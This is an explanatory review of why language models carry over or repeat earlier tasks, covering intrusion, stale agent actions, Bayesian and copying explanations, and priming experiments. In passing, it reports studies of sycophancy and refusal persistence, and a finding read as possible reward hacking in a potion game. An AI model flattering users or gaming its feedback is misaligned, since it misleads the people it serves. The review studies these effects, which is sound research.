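# Why language models keep doing the task they have just done

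## What task repetition is and how it shows itself

Task repetition is a language model's tendency to repeat its previous task, or carry over parts of it, when the new request does not call for it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked how to call a Python function nested inside another, and the reply was a tutorial of about 500 words with several blocks of code. The user then wrote "Reflect on your response". Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produced another full tutorial on nested functions in the same style, with no reflection. It came closer to reflecting when the researchers removed the first tutorial from its input.

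Researchers have come across this behaviour, often while studying something else, and have called it task interference, context pollution, conversational inertia or contextual inertia. The terms differ in meaning, and the studies behind them measured different things.

### What the model reads at each turn

A chat model's only record of a conversation is its text. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software assembles one input from the developer's instructions, all earlier user messages and replies in order, and the new message. From this input, the model predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, and the *history* is everything in the input before the current request. An agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing actions, such as web searches or commands. Its history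 also includes those actions and the resulting observations.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, write this down compactly. Let $u_k$ be the user's $k$-th message and $r_k$ the reply to it. After $L$ turns the history is $h = \{(u_1, r_1), \dots, (u_L, r_L)\}$, and the next reply is

$$r_{L+1} = \arg\max_r P_\theta(r \mid u_{L+1}, h),$$

that is, the reply to which a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the highest probability in view of both the new message and the history. If the new message starts an unrelated task, the history should ideally make no difference, so that $r_{L+1}$ depends on $u_{L+1}$ alone. Nothing in the set-up guarantees this. Markers in the text indicate who wrote what, but the old tutorial and the new request arrive in the same stream. Some products do trim the stream (coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor discard or summarise older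 material), though Huang and colleagues describe the full history as the usual default.

Because the history is only text, an experimenter can also create a *prefilled history* by writing the earlier turns and presenting them to the model as if they had taken place. Gupta and colleagues did this, using the correct answers from their datasets as the model's earlier replies.

A second distinction is between base models and instruction-tuned models. Developers train a *base model* only to predict the text in a very large collection. Given a transcript of a chat, it continues the transcript, and may well write the user's next message too. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to answer as an assistant, using requests with suitable replies and often judgements of which replies are better. Many open models come in both versions, which allows a fairly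 clean comparison. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) compared seven such pairs and found that the two versions process a repeated word differently. Its experiments used only single words, so they bear on one possible cause of task repetition but don't measure task repetition itself.

### Four forms of repetition

Papers on task repetition tend to treat four different behaviours as one. The four should have separate names, because a finding about one may not hold for the others.

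*Re-choosing* is the form of task repetition in which a model that is free to pick its next task picks the one it has just done, which breaks no instruction. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, where models played an alchemy game with six potions. In each round the model chose a potion to brew and then guessed its ingredients, and the software added these choices to the next prompt. Human players chose the same potion as in the previous round with an average probability of 0.54. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro about as often, and Centaur, a model specially trained on psychology experiments, less often.

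In *intrusion*, by contrast, the user explicitly switches tasks and the model starts the new one, but pieces of the old one turn up in it. In another conversation from Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had written a function that plots data with UMAP, a method for reducing many dimensions to two. The user then asked for t-SNE, another such method. The new function used t-SNE but kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which the researchers report is incompatible with the t-SNE routine. The second Python tutorial is an extreme case, in which the old task replaced the new one entirely. The researchers call this "intent override".

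Experimenters look for intrusion either by changing the task while keeping the history or by removing the model's earlier replies. What they can conclude depends on the outcome they score. Gupta and colleagues measured the change in accuracy after task switches as sharp as going from classifying film reviews to answering algebra questions. A wrong algebra answer after six film reviews is a sign of interference, but it doesn't show whether any part of the classification task appeared in the answer.

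The third behaviour, which this report calls *stale action*, occurs when an agent repeats an action, or keeps to a course of action, that no longer fits. *STAPO* (2026) describes an example of literal repetition from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A small agent looked at a CD on a shelf, received an unchanged observation, and looked at the same CD again in the next step.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures a looser form of task repetition. Partway through recorded runs, the researchers replaced only the task description and counted how often the model still issued the action that had come next under the old task. In one case, the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The model, a Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained on agent runs, restated this task correctly in its reasoning but then put the phone it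 was holding in a drawer. It was continuing the old plan, though strictly speaking it did not repeat an earlier action.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) instead measure whether a search agent ever changes strategy after a series of fruitless searches. Studies of long agent runs and experiments on who did the earlier work mostly cover actions that are stale in one of these senses. An exact repeat and an unchanged strategy may well have different causes.

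Finally, a *persistent manner* is a way of responding that carries over from one question to the next, even though the task itself doesn't repeat. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion) and hallucination (which they define as any wrong answer to a factual question). They found that a refusal, for instance, makes another refusal more likely on the next question. They also traced this form of repetition in the models' internal states. The other measurements inside the model concern the stale actions of agents.

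### Four explanations for the same reply

One explanation, *discourse continuation*, is that the model continues the text as similar texts usually continue, and these tend to stay with one activity. Another, *lexical recency*, is that recently seen words and formats become more probable, whatever task they belonged to. A third, *inferred user intent*, is that the model takes the history as evidence that the user wants the same task again. A fourth, *local consistency*, is that the model stays consistent with what it has just said or done.

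The second Python tutorial is consistent with all of the explanations, so collecting more conversations like this one would not help to choose between them. Pages that begin as programming tutorials usually continue that way. The input was full of code blocks and words like "function" and "inner". People who ask a chatbot to reflect on an answer often want a better answer, so a new tutorial is a conceivable reading of the request. The first tutorial was also in the conversation history as the model's own work.

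### Why a repeat rate settles so little

All four explanations are meant to explain *carryover*, the change in what a model does now that is caused by what the history contains. A count of repeats does not measure this. A player of the alchemy game with no memory would have no carryover, but if it picked one potion 80% of the time and each of the other five 4% of the time, it would choose the same potion twice in a row with a probability of $0.8^2 + 5 \times 0.04^2 \approx 0.65$. This is well above the human figure of 0.54.

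A *standing preference* is a tendency to choose one task over another with no history present. For example, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured the easier, two-ingredient potions more strongly than people did, and some models tended to choose whichever potion was listed first. Experimenters have to measure these preferences separately before they can attribute any repeats to the history.

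Simhi and colleagues treat a conversation as a chain with two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent, and estimate how likely the model is to stay in each. If the previous reply has no influence, a refusal is equally likely after a refusal and after an ordinary answer, and the two probabilities of staying add up to 1. In one of their sycophancy tests, where the user suggests a wrong answer, a non-sycophantic reply followed another 89% of the time on average across three open models, and a sycophantic reply followed another 25% of the time, giving a sum of 1.14. The 89% alone overstates the persistence, because the rate of non-sycophantic replies was still 75% after a sycophantic one, a gap of 14 points. For refusals in one test set, the probabilities of staying were 90% and 67%, giving a sum of 1.57 and a gap of 57 points.

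Even the larger gap is a somewhat doubtful measure of carryover. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to keep each conversation coherent, and the effect weakened when they shuffled the topics. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but we would expect roughly the same result if similar questions drew similar replies even without any memory of earlier turns. The same worry applies to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which defines inertia as the similarity in meaning between a model's final answer and its preceding reply, because two successive replies about the same problem should resemble each other even without carryover.

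An agent may also repeat a mistake because the situation leads it to the same mistake each time. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents that solve visual puzzles on a screen and let them retry after they had made a level unsolvable. In 79% of the retries, the agent ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Agents with the full history of their first attempt returned to the dead end at least as often as agents without it, so access to that history cannot explain why the agents without it repeated the mistake.

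The user may also want the model to carry on. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, the prefilled record of fruitless searches ends with the instruction "Continue your investigation from where you left off, then answer the question." An agent that keeps searching along the same line is arguably following that instruction. Xiao and Yu compare this record with an equally long record of neutral searches, which addresses the objection that any long history would have the same effect. The comparison does less to rule out that the agent is doing what the user seems to want, because "where you left off" refers to a different place in each record.

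### When continuing is right

Most continuation is useful because users often write messages that depend on earlier ones. "Make it shorter", for example, means nothing on its own. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the user messages in real conversations and found that only 36.4% could be understood without the earlier conversation. When they deleted the whole history, the quality of the replies dropped substantially.

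Agents depend on their past work in a similar way. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning lowered its score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping only the latest piece of reasoning preserved the full score. Repetition can also result from missing history rather than too much of it. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already received, it issued another command and ran into the same error again.

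The best amount of history to show an agent seems to depend on the task. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that saw their full history with agents that saw only the last six rounds. Seeing the full history raised GPT-4o-mini's score on ALFWorld's household chores from 52.5 to 62.0 but lowered its score in a maze from 82.0 to 62.0. They attribute the harm to models imitating their own earlier replies as if they were worked examples, which does little damage when the next step resembles the last one but a lot when the agent needs to try another route.

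Whether a continuation is mistaken therefore has to be judged against the current request, and resemblance to earlier work is not evidence of a mistake by itself. Huang and colleagues accordingly told the model that annotated their conversations to flag only carryover that was clearly harmful or incorrect, and to ignore normal continuity. Under that rule, it flagged about 14% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. A single reply can contain both appropriate and mistaken carryover. When the user asked for t-SNE, the new function correctly plotted the same data as the old one but also kept the old distance setting, which was a mistake.

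When the model is free to choose what to do, it is harder to say what counts as a mistake. In the alchemy game, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during play but much worse on a surprise test covering all the potions, because they had kept brewing the ones they already knew. Molinaro and colleagues see signs of reward hacking here, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. But a player who wanted to make as many successful potions as possible would also have kept brewing the familiar ones.

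## What each explanation claims and predicts

An explanation of carryover has to name the feature of the history that causes it. If the explanation is right, changing that feature alone should change how often the model repeats its task, and changing other features should make little difference. In discourse continuation, inferred user intent and local consistency, the model uses the history as evidence about something it cannot observe directly. These explanations therefore share a mathematical form and several predictions. Lexical recency involves no such inference, so it is easier to distinguish from the others.

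### Repetition as inference about something hidden

Let $h$ be the history and $z$ the hidden thing that affects which task comes next. The probability of another round of the same task is then

$$P(\text{same} \mid h) = \sum_z P(\text{same} \mid z, h)\,P(z \mid h).$$

Each term is the probability of the same task if $z$ were true, weighted by how plausible $z$ is given the history. Under discourse continuation, $z$ is the kind of text the model is continuing. Under inferred user intent, it is what the user wants, and under local consistency, it is the character or plan of whoever writes the replies.

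The version about texts comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although its developers never explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues assume that a hidden concept governs each training document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography (name, nationality, occupation). To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the sentences so far, and a list of examples triggers the same inference.

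They also prove that the inference settles on the right concept if the concepts are different enough. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to $e^{nr}$, where $r$ measures how much better or worse the wrong concept accounts for an average example. When the concepts are different enough, $r$ tends to a negative number and the wrong concepts fade exponentially. They need to be different because a list of examples doesn't read like ordinary text. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each example has to add more information about the concept than these unnatural jumps remove. When trained on a small artificial dataset built this way, both transformers (the design behind today's language models) and an older type of network learned from examples, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training documents.

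This theory covers how a model infers which task a list of examples illustrates, but not whether the next message will ask for that task again. It predicts task repetition only if we also assume that texts differ in how long they stay with one activity, and that models have learned to recognise which kind of text they are processing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of all chatbot sessions are "batch" sessions, such as working through a pile of invoices, in which each task is followed by the same task with probability 0.95. The other half are "mixed" sessions, in which that probability is 0.5. The model has learned these figures, but the sessions aren't labelled as batch or mixed. Before the model has seen any repeats, the probability that the next task will be the same is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$.

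A repeat is 1.9 times as probable in a batch session as in a mixed one (0.95 against 0.5), so each repeat multiplies the odds of a batch session by 1.9. After $k$ repeats,

$$P(\text{batch} \mid k) = \frac{0.95^k}{0.95^k + 0.5^k},$$

and the probability of the same task next is $0.95\,P(\text{batch} \mid k) + 0.5\,(1 - P(\text{batch} \mid k))$.

| What the model has seen | Probability of a batch session | Probability of the same task next |
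|---|---|---|
| No repeats yet | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| One repeat | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Two repeats | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Three repeats | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Three repeats, then one switch | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Any history, and the user says a coin decides whether the task changes | no longer relevant | 0.50 |

Only the rise from 0.725 to 0.89 is carryover, because 0.725 is the overall repeat rate across sessions. If every session repeated its task at that rate, the model would start at 0.725 and stay there however many repeats occurred. The inference explanation therefore predicts that the probability of another repeat rises with each repeat and falls after a switch. In this example, one switch multiplies the odds of a batch session by 0.1, which more than cancels the effect of three repeats.

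The slope is easy to miss because repeating the task is the more probable option in every row of the table except the last. In those rows, a model that always gave its most probable answer would repeat the task whatever the history, and so would a model that simply copied. Experimenters have to look at probabilities, or at many sampled replies, to tell the two apart.

Small transformers can make inferences like this one very accurately when the data are clean. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one on tosses of a coin whose probability of landing on 1 was either 0.2 or 0.8, which is similar to the choice between batch and mixed sessions. They trained another on coins with any bias. On sequences from the two-bias coins, knowing that only two biases are possible reduces an ideal Bayesian predictor's error by 2.290 bits over 256 tosses. The reduction for the transformer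 was 2.293 bits.

Another of their tests more closely resembles a user changing task. The transformer had learned only from sequences whose source stayed the same throughout. Each source had two independent parts, and in the test the researchers replaced one or both after 256 tokens without any signal. An ideal predictor that assumes a fixed source keeps using the old data after such a change, so its predictions get worse. The transformer's predictions got worse by nearly the same amount. With both parts replaced, its extra error late in the sequence was 0.350 bits per token, against a predicted 0.345. A model could therefore show intrusion even if it reasons correctly about the history, because it wrongly assumes that tasks seldom change.

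Large language models fit the formula less well. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian learner has when the order of the data carries no information. In the example above, a Bayesian model at the start of a session should give a repeat the same probability, 0.725, on the next turn and on the tenth turn from now, because it hasn't yet seen the turns in between. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, where their predictions drifted as they generated long continuations of simple synthetic data. These are old models and the data were not conversations, but the result is a good reason to treat the formula as an idealisation. A model might respond to the right features of the history, but too strongly or too weakly.

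### Discourse continuation

If discourse continuation is right, carryover depends on what kind of text the whole input resembles. It should grow when the history resembles texts devoted to one activity and shrink when the history has already moved between activities. Rewording the earlier turns should have little effect if they still read as the same kind of text. Base models should show carryover, since training on text prediction is supposed to produce it, and further training as an assistant might weaken it.

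Some older evidence suggests that such training does not remove a model's tendency to produce probable text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often, which should not affect the count. An assistant may likewise tend to take the usual next step in a conversation after the user has asked for something else, although counting errors are quite different from task repetition.

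Simhi and colleagues offer a more direct hint. They found that behaviours persist more in coherent conversations, but this could be because similar questions draw similar replies. They also compared replies to the same question when it appeared in more than one place across 100 conversations. Llama 3.1 sometimes refused, flattered or erred in one place and not in another, and these differences were generally more common in the coherent conversations than in the ones with shuffled topics. We would expect this if a coherent conversation gives the model stronger evidence about how the text continues. But they counted only whether the answers differed, not whether each one moved towards the behaviour just before it.

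### Inferred user intent

The inferred user intent explanation is similar, except that the model infers what the user wants instead of what kind of text it is reading. If so, the user's messages should affect carryover more than the model's own replies do. Carryover should increase when the user thanks the model for a reply and decrease when the user complains.

This explanation predicts most sharply that carryover should vanish once the model knows what the user wants. If the user says that a coin flip decides whether the task changes, the earlier tasks are no longer evidence about the next one, and the probability in the example goes to 0.5 after any history. A real model might prefer one of the tasks regardless of history, so it should be compared with a model that reads the same statement and no history, rather than with 0.5.

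The statement has to cover whatever the experimenter scores. In the plotting example, the user asked for t-SNE but didn't specify the distance setting, so a model trying to guess what the user wanted might well have kept the old setting.

The same prediction can be made without inferred intent. A text in which someone announces a coin toss is a different kind of text, and a model that had learned how such texts continue would also stop predicting another repeat. The coin toss can therefore distinguish explanations based on inference from those based on copying, but it does little to show whether the model is making inferences about the text or about the user. To test this, an experimenter could keep the history and change the user, for instance by saying that the earlier requests came from a colleague and that a new user is now typing. The transcript would still stay with one activity, but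 it would be weak evidence about what the new user wants.

Models are sometimes still influenced by a request after the user has rejected or replaced it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a benchmark in which users propose a change and then reject it, or replace one requirement with another, in tasks involving tools, code, databases and mathematics. Merely mentioning a change that the user then rejected could derail the task, which would not happen if models tracked the user's wishes well. The researchers suggest that models treat anything mentioned in the conversation as still in force.

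The inferred-intent explanation could still hold if the models tried to infer the user's wishes and did it badly. We can check this by asking a model what the user wants and seeing whether its behaviour matches its answer. In the cellphone example, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained restated the new task correctly but its behaviour did not match, so a misread request is a poor explanation.

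### Local consistency

Local consistency is the claim that a model's own earlier actions count as evidence of what it will do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this could arise in any model that learns by prediction and then acts on its own predictions.

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts that the prize is in box 1. But when the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and the choice goes into its record. In every record it learned from, the prize was in box 1 whenever box 1 was opened, so the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the correct probability is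 still one half.

Ortega and colleagues trace the error to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let $a$ be the action, $o$ what the model observes afterwards, and $z$ the hidden state. The two ways of updating are

$$P(z \mid a, o) \propto P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z, a)$$

$$P(z \mid do(a), o) \propto P(z)\,P(o \mid z, a).$$

The top line is correct when someone else who knows $z$ chose the action. The bottom line is for an action the model chose itself, marked $do(a)$. It leaves out $P(a \mid z)$ because the model chose without knowing $z$, so its choice is no evidence about $z$. The model can still learn from the action's results.

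Suppose that the model in the worked example now picks the tasks itself, having learned from people who knew whether they had a batch to get through. Three repeats that the model chose itself are no evidence about the session, so its probability of repeating should stay at 0.725. If it treats its own choices as if an informed person had made them, the probability rises to 0.89 as before. The model would then treat a run of tasks that began by chance as a reason to continue.

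Under this mechanism, if the model samples its choices from its own probabilities, sessions that open with repeats drift towards a higher repeat rate, and sessions that open with switches drift towards a lower one. In the long run, half the sessions repeat at a rate of 0.95 and half at 0.5, so the average across sessions stays at 0.725. Treating its own choices as evidence therefore makes the model's sessions differ from each other more than they should, but it doesn't change the average. A steady rise in the average repeat rate over many sessions of free choice would need some further cause. So would the drift that Falck and colleagues measured in self-generated data.

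The mechanism also gives no special weight to the model's own acts. In the box example, the model goes wrong because it treats its own action like the expert's, so a log of somebody else's work should carry over just as much. The stronger claim, that a model sticks to what *it* has said or done, requires a hidden $z$ that belongs to the writer of the replies. A model could learn such a $z$ from dialogue, since in most written dialogue what a speaker has said is presumably a better guide to that speaker's next remark than to anyone else's. If so, carryover should fall when the same earlier work appears under another assistant's name, and prefilled history should have its full effect as long as it appears under the model's own name.

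When the hidden state is known, the two ways of updating agree, and the evidence the model generated itself no longer matters. This kind of carryover should therefore also disappear if the user announces the result of the coin toss. Changing who the earlier work is attributed to is a better test of local consistency than stating what the user wants.

### Lexical recency

According to the lexical recency explanation, a model repeats a task because words that have recently appeared become more likely to appear again. This boost should grow with the number of times a word has appeared and fade with lag. A passage that uses the old task's vocabulary for another purpose should have much the same effect as the task itself. Paraphrasing the history should remove the effect, even if the task is still obvious. Announcing a coin toss should make no difference to the effect.

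*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) gives an unusually simple demonstration of repetition in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and which nobody had asked for and no task involved. They then counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. In both models they tested, more insertions led to more repetitions.

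In longer actions, the effect of the words is hard to separate from the effect of their meaning. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents whose call to a software tool has just failed. It compares the log-probability of issuing the same call again in three conditions: before any attempt, after the call and a neutral acknowledgement, and after the call and its error message. The change from the first condition to the second is the effect of having the call in the history, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of learning that it failed.

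In six small instruction-tuned models, recording a failed call made the models more likely to repeat it. The probability of the failed action, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase, and adding an instruction not to repeat it did not help. Lexical recency predicts both results. It predicts that the instruction won't help because the instruction has to contain the words it forbids.

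The 83% is still an upper limit on what lexical recency can explain here. The failed call appeared in the transcript as the agent's own action, so local consistency also predicts that seeing it would encourage a repeat. Separating the two explanations would require attributing the same string to another speaker. Gumaan also found that replacing the call with an automatically generated description of the failure removed 76% of the increase. This favours lexical recency, because the agent could still read what had gone wrong and had lost only the exact text of the call. The models were tiny by current standards (at most 1.7 billion parameters), and the effect of the wording was smaller in the larger ones.

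Lexical recency explains little when a model repeats a task in different words, as when a search agent keeps using an unsuccessful strategy but words each query differently.

### Learning from examples, and a shortcut from training

Two further explanations could produce the same behaviour, and an experiment that ignored them might credit the wrong cause.

One explanation is that the history teaches the model a task. Six film reviews with their classifications act as six worked examples, even if nobody meant them to, and Wan and colleagues explain the inertia of agents along these lines. Under the theory of Xie and colleagues, this learning is itself inference about a hidden concept, so the explanation can look the same as discourse continuation. The two differ because a model can know how to do a task without expecting to be given it again. For example, it could have learned to classify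 reviews well and still expect the next message to be about algebra.

If learning from examples is the cause, carryover should depend on complete examples, with both the problem and the answer. A history in which the user and the model only talked about film reviews should produce little carryover. The model should also learn a wrong rule from wrong answers in the history and apply it later, whereas wrong answers would not weaken a general expectation of more film reviews.

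Familiar tasks may need fewer examples than new ones. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on artificial tasks such as predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. A weighted average of two Bayesian predictors matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly. One predictor assumes the urn is among those seen in training, and the other estimates its contents from the balls drawn so far. In a chat, film reviews would be a familiar task, and a single example might be enough to identify it. A made-up rule for sorting nonsense words would take several examples, and its carryover should build up more slowly.

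The other rival explanation is a habit learned in training. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions, and the expert's previous action is often an excellent predictor of the next one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the result the copycat problem. Their example is a car at a red light. The expert keeps braking until the light turns green, then keeps accelerating. A system that repeats the previous action predicts every action correctly except the one when the light changes. It scores nearly perfectly on the recordings, but when it drives on the road, it stays stopped after the light turns green.

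Wen and colleagues name two conditions for the problem: the expert's actions stay similar over time, and the learner can recover past actions from what it sees. They looked for signs of the problem in six simulated robots. In all six, past actions predicted the imitator's next action better than they predicted the expert's, and imitators with a larger gap tended to perform worse. Some imitators trained on a running robot never took a first step.

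A sign of such a shortcut is that giving the system more information makes it better on recordings but worse in use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings well but is useless for driving. The paper also cites an earlier driving study in a realistic video game, where a system with access to its past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without. When driving, however, the system with that access covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and had about twice as many collisions.

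Language agents that learn from recorded runs meet both of Wen's conditions, because most steps in those runs continue from the previous one and the history lists every earlier action. Liu and colleagues make this argument about their own agents, and report that the agents stuck to the old task's action more as training went on.

Unlike inference, a copycat habit should persist after the user announces a coin toss. Switches already in the history should barely affect it, whereas the Bayesian model in the worked example drops from 0.89 to 0.68. The habit should be strongest in models trained on long, steady runs, and it could be absent from their base model. Unlike lexical recency, it attaches specifically to actions, so quoting the words of an old action in a user's message should not trigger it.

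### Whether the explanations compete

One objection to treating these explanations as rivals is that they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models, with Bayesian accounts at the top and circuits such as induction heads at the bottom. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them, which sounds like lexical recency. But if copying is how a network carries out discourse continuation, both explanations of repetition can be true, just as arithmetic and transistors both explain why a calculator gave 12.

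In small networks, copying can indeed be how inference gets done. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, with fresh probabilities for every sequence. The ideal estimate that symbol $j$ will follow symbol $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $N_i$ counts all the transitions from $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. With two symbols, if B has followed A on all three occasions, the estimate for B is 4/5. The transformers developed induction heads that tallied the earlier continuations in this way, and their accuracy approached that of the ideal predictor. A circuit that copies in proportion to such counts is performing the inference.

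Feder and Urbanke found the same agreement by measuring how well their transformers predicted tokens. The networks copied earlier continuations about as much as was useful for prediction. When the tokens were independent, so that copying could not help, the networks gained nothing from token order. When order did help, they gained 0.263 bits from it, and the ideal predictor gained 0.262.

So an active copying circuit, of the kind that studies of models' internal states look for, would not refute discourse continuation. The objection does not apply to lexical recency as defined here, which is a claim about which inputs make a difference. It says that recent words become more probable *whatever task they belonged to*. A copying circuit that stopped when the user announced a coin toss and resumed when the user started a batch would contradict lexical recency, because its copying would depend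 on an inference about the session.

The remaining question is therefore which changes to the history alter the model's behaviour, and by how much. This can be answered without examining the model's internals, since Wurgaft and colleagues predicted their transformers' outputs without looking at the weights. An experimenter can reword the history, attribute it to someone else, insert a switch of task or state the user's wishes, and compare the shift in probability with what each explanation predicts. Ku and colleagues argue that departures from the ideal are also informative, because they point to behaviour that needs a lower-level explanation. If three earlier repeats still raised the probability of a fourth after the user had let a coin decide, ideal inference about the session could not account for the rise, and a copying circuit or a copycat habit would be the natural explanations to test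 next.

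## Experiments on repeated words

Psychologists call it *priming* when a recent experience makes a related response easier or more likely. In repetition priming, the simplest kind, the experience is a word and the response involves the same word again. The priming experiments in this section don't offer models a choice of task, so they measure the effect of words with few other influences. They can therefore test whether this effect grows each time a word appears and fades with lag, as lexical recency predicts.

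### Priming in base and instruction-tuned models

Ren and Wang measured repetition priming in seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In their first experiment, the models classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target nouns appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other nouns between appearances. The earlier nouns and their answers stayed in the input until the researchers cleared it for the next target.

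They scored each answer by its log-probability margin,

$$M = \log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect}),$$

and defined priming as the margin at a later appearance minus the margin at the first. At a margin of 0, both answers are equally likely. Each further unit multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7, assuming natural logarithms.

By the fourth appearance, priming in the base models was between 5.04 and 6.89 units, so the odds of the correct answer were roughly 150 to 980 times their value at the first appearance. Priming in the instruction-tuned models ranged from +3.80 for Phi-4 to −4.14 for Qwen2.5-14B, and in two of them repetition made the correct answer less likely.

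Lag also affected base and instruction-tuned models differently. In the base models, each additional noun between appearances changed the margin by between −0.04 and +0.02, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the instruction-tuned models, each additional noun lowered the margin by 0.09 to 0.34, and the decline was statistically reliable in five of the eight. The margin fell by 0.30 per noun in the tuned Llama 3, so increasing the lag from 1 to 15 would lower it by about 4 units, twice that model's average priming at the fourth appearance.

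The second experiment is closer to lexical recency, because the models had to produce the repeated word themselves. They completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where the target was "rash", a word that only 9% of people supply. Each of 21 targets fitted four different sentences, with 1, 3 or 7 other sentences in between. After three earlier appearances, the target was 8 to 62 times as probable in the base models (a log-probability increase of 2.11 to 4.12) and about 2 to 6 times as probable in the tuned models (an increase of 0.61 to 1.85). Again, the effect declined with lag only in the tuned models.

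People did the same two tasks. They took 648 milliseconds on average to sort a noun the first time it appeared and 539 milliseconds the fourth time. In the sentence task, they produced the target 11.2% of the time without earlier exposure and 41.7% of the time after three exposures. Their priming faded with lag, as in the tuned models, but it never turned negative. Milliseconds and log-probabilities have no common scale, so only the shapes of the effects can be compared.

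Size alone doesn't explain the negative results. Among the tuned Qwen2.5 models, priming fell steadily with size, from +3.78 in the smallest to −4.14 in the largest. But Phi-4 has as many parameters as the largest Qwen and showed the strongest priming of all the tuned models.

### What else the priming scores contain

In the sorting experiment, a model could look up the answer that had followed the same noun earlier. To test this, Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots. Priming in the base models fell to an average of 0.70 units, about 15% of the full effect, so most of it had come from seeing the noun together with its answer. Average priming became negative in all eight tuned models, although the largest Qwen still showed positive priming at the two shortest lags. Ren and Wang interpret this to mean that the tuned models treat the incomplete record as evidence against their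 earlier answer. Another possibility is that a long column of unanswered questions is strange input for a chat assistant.

The scores also reflect practice at the task. The target first appeared as the first noun in the input, with no solved examples before it, while its fourth appearance followed 6 solved examples at the shortest lag and 48 at the longest. A further test gives some idea of how much practice matters. The base version of Llama 3 learned to sort nouns under the labels A and B, starting from a margin of 0.98. The researchers then swapped the labels, gave it eight warm-up items and tested it on old and new nouns. The margin was 5.02 for the old nouns and 4.02 for the new ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at the task, although the swap probably lowered the margin for the old nouns, since their earlier answers were now wrong.

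Longer lags also gave the base models more solved examples to learn from, which may have hidden some fading in priming. When dots replaced the answers, leaving less to learn from, priming shrank at every step from the shortest lag to the longest in six of the seven base models. In Llama 3, for example, it fell from 1.52 to 1.24. Priming from a repeated word therefore lasts well in base models but probably fades a little.

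Even the sentence-completion result could come from inference rather than from a separate pull toward repeated words. A word that has been the answer three times in a short list is likely to be the answer again, so an ideal predictor that counts earlier continuations would also raise its probability.

### Where the word has to reappear

In both experiments, the word (or its answer) came back in the same kind of slot as before. *When More Becomes Less*, by a different Wang (2026), shows how much the slot matters. The study gave models a block of up to 30 copies of one noun, then measured the noun's probability either directly after the block or at the end of a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

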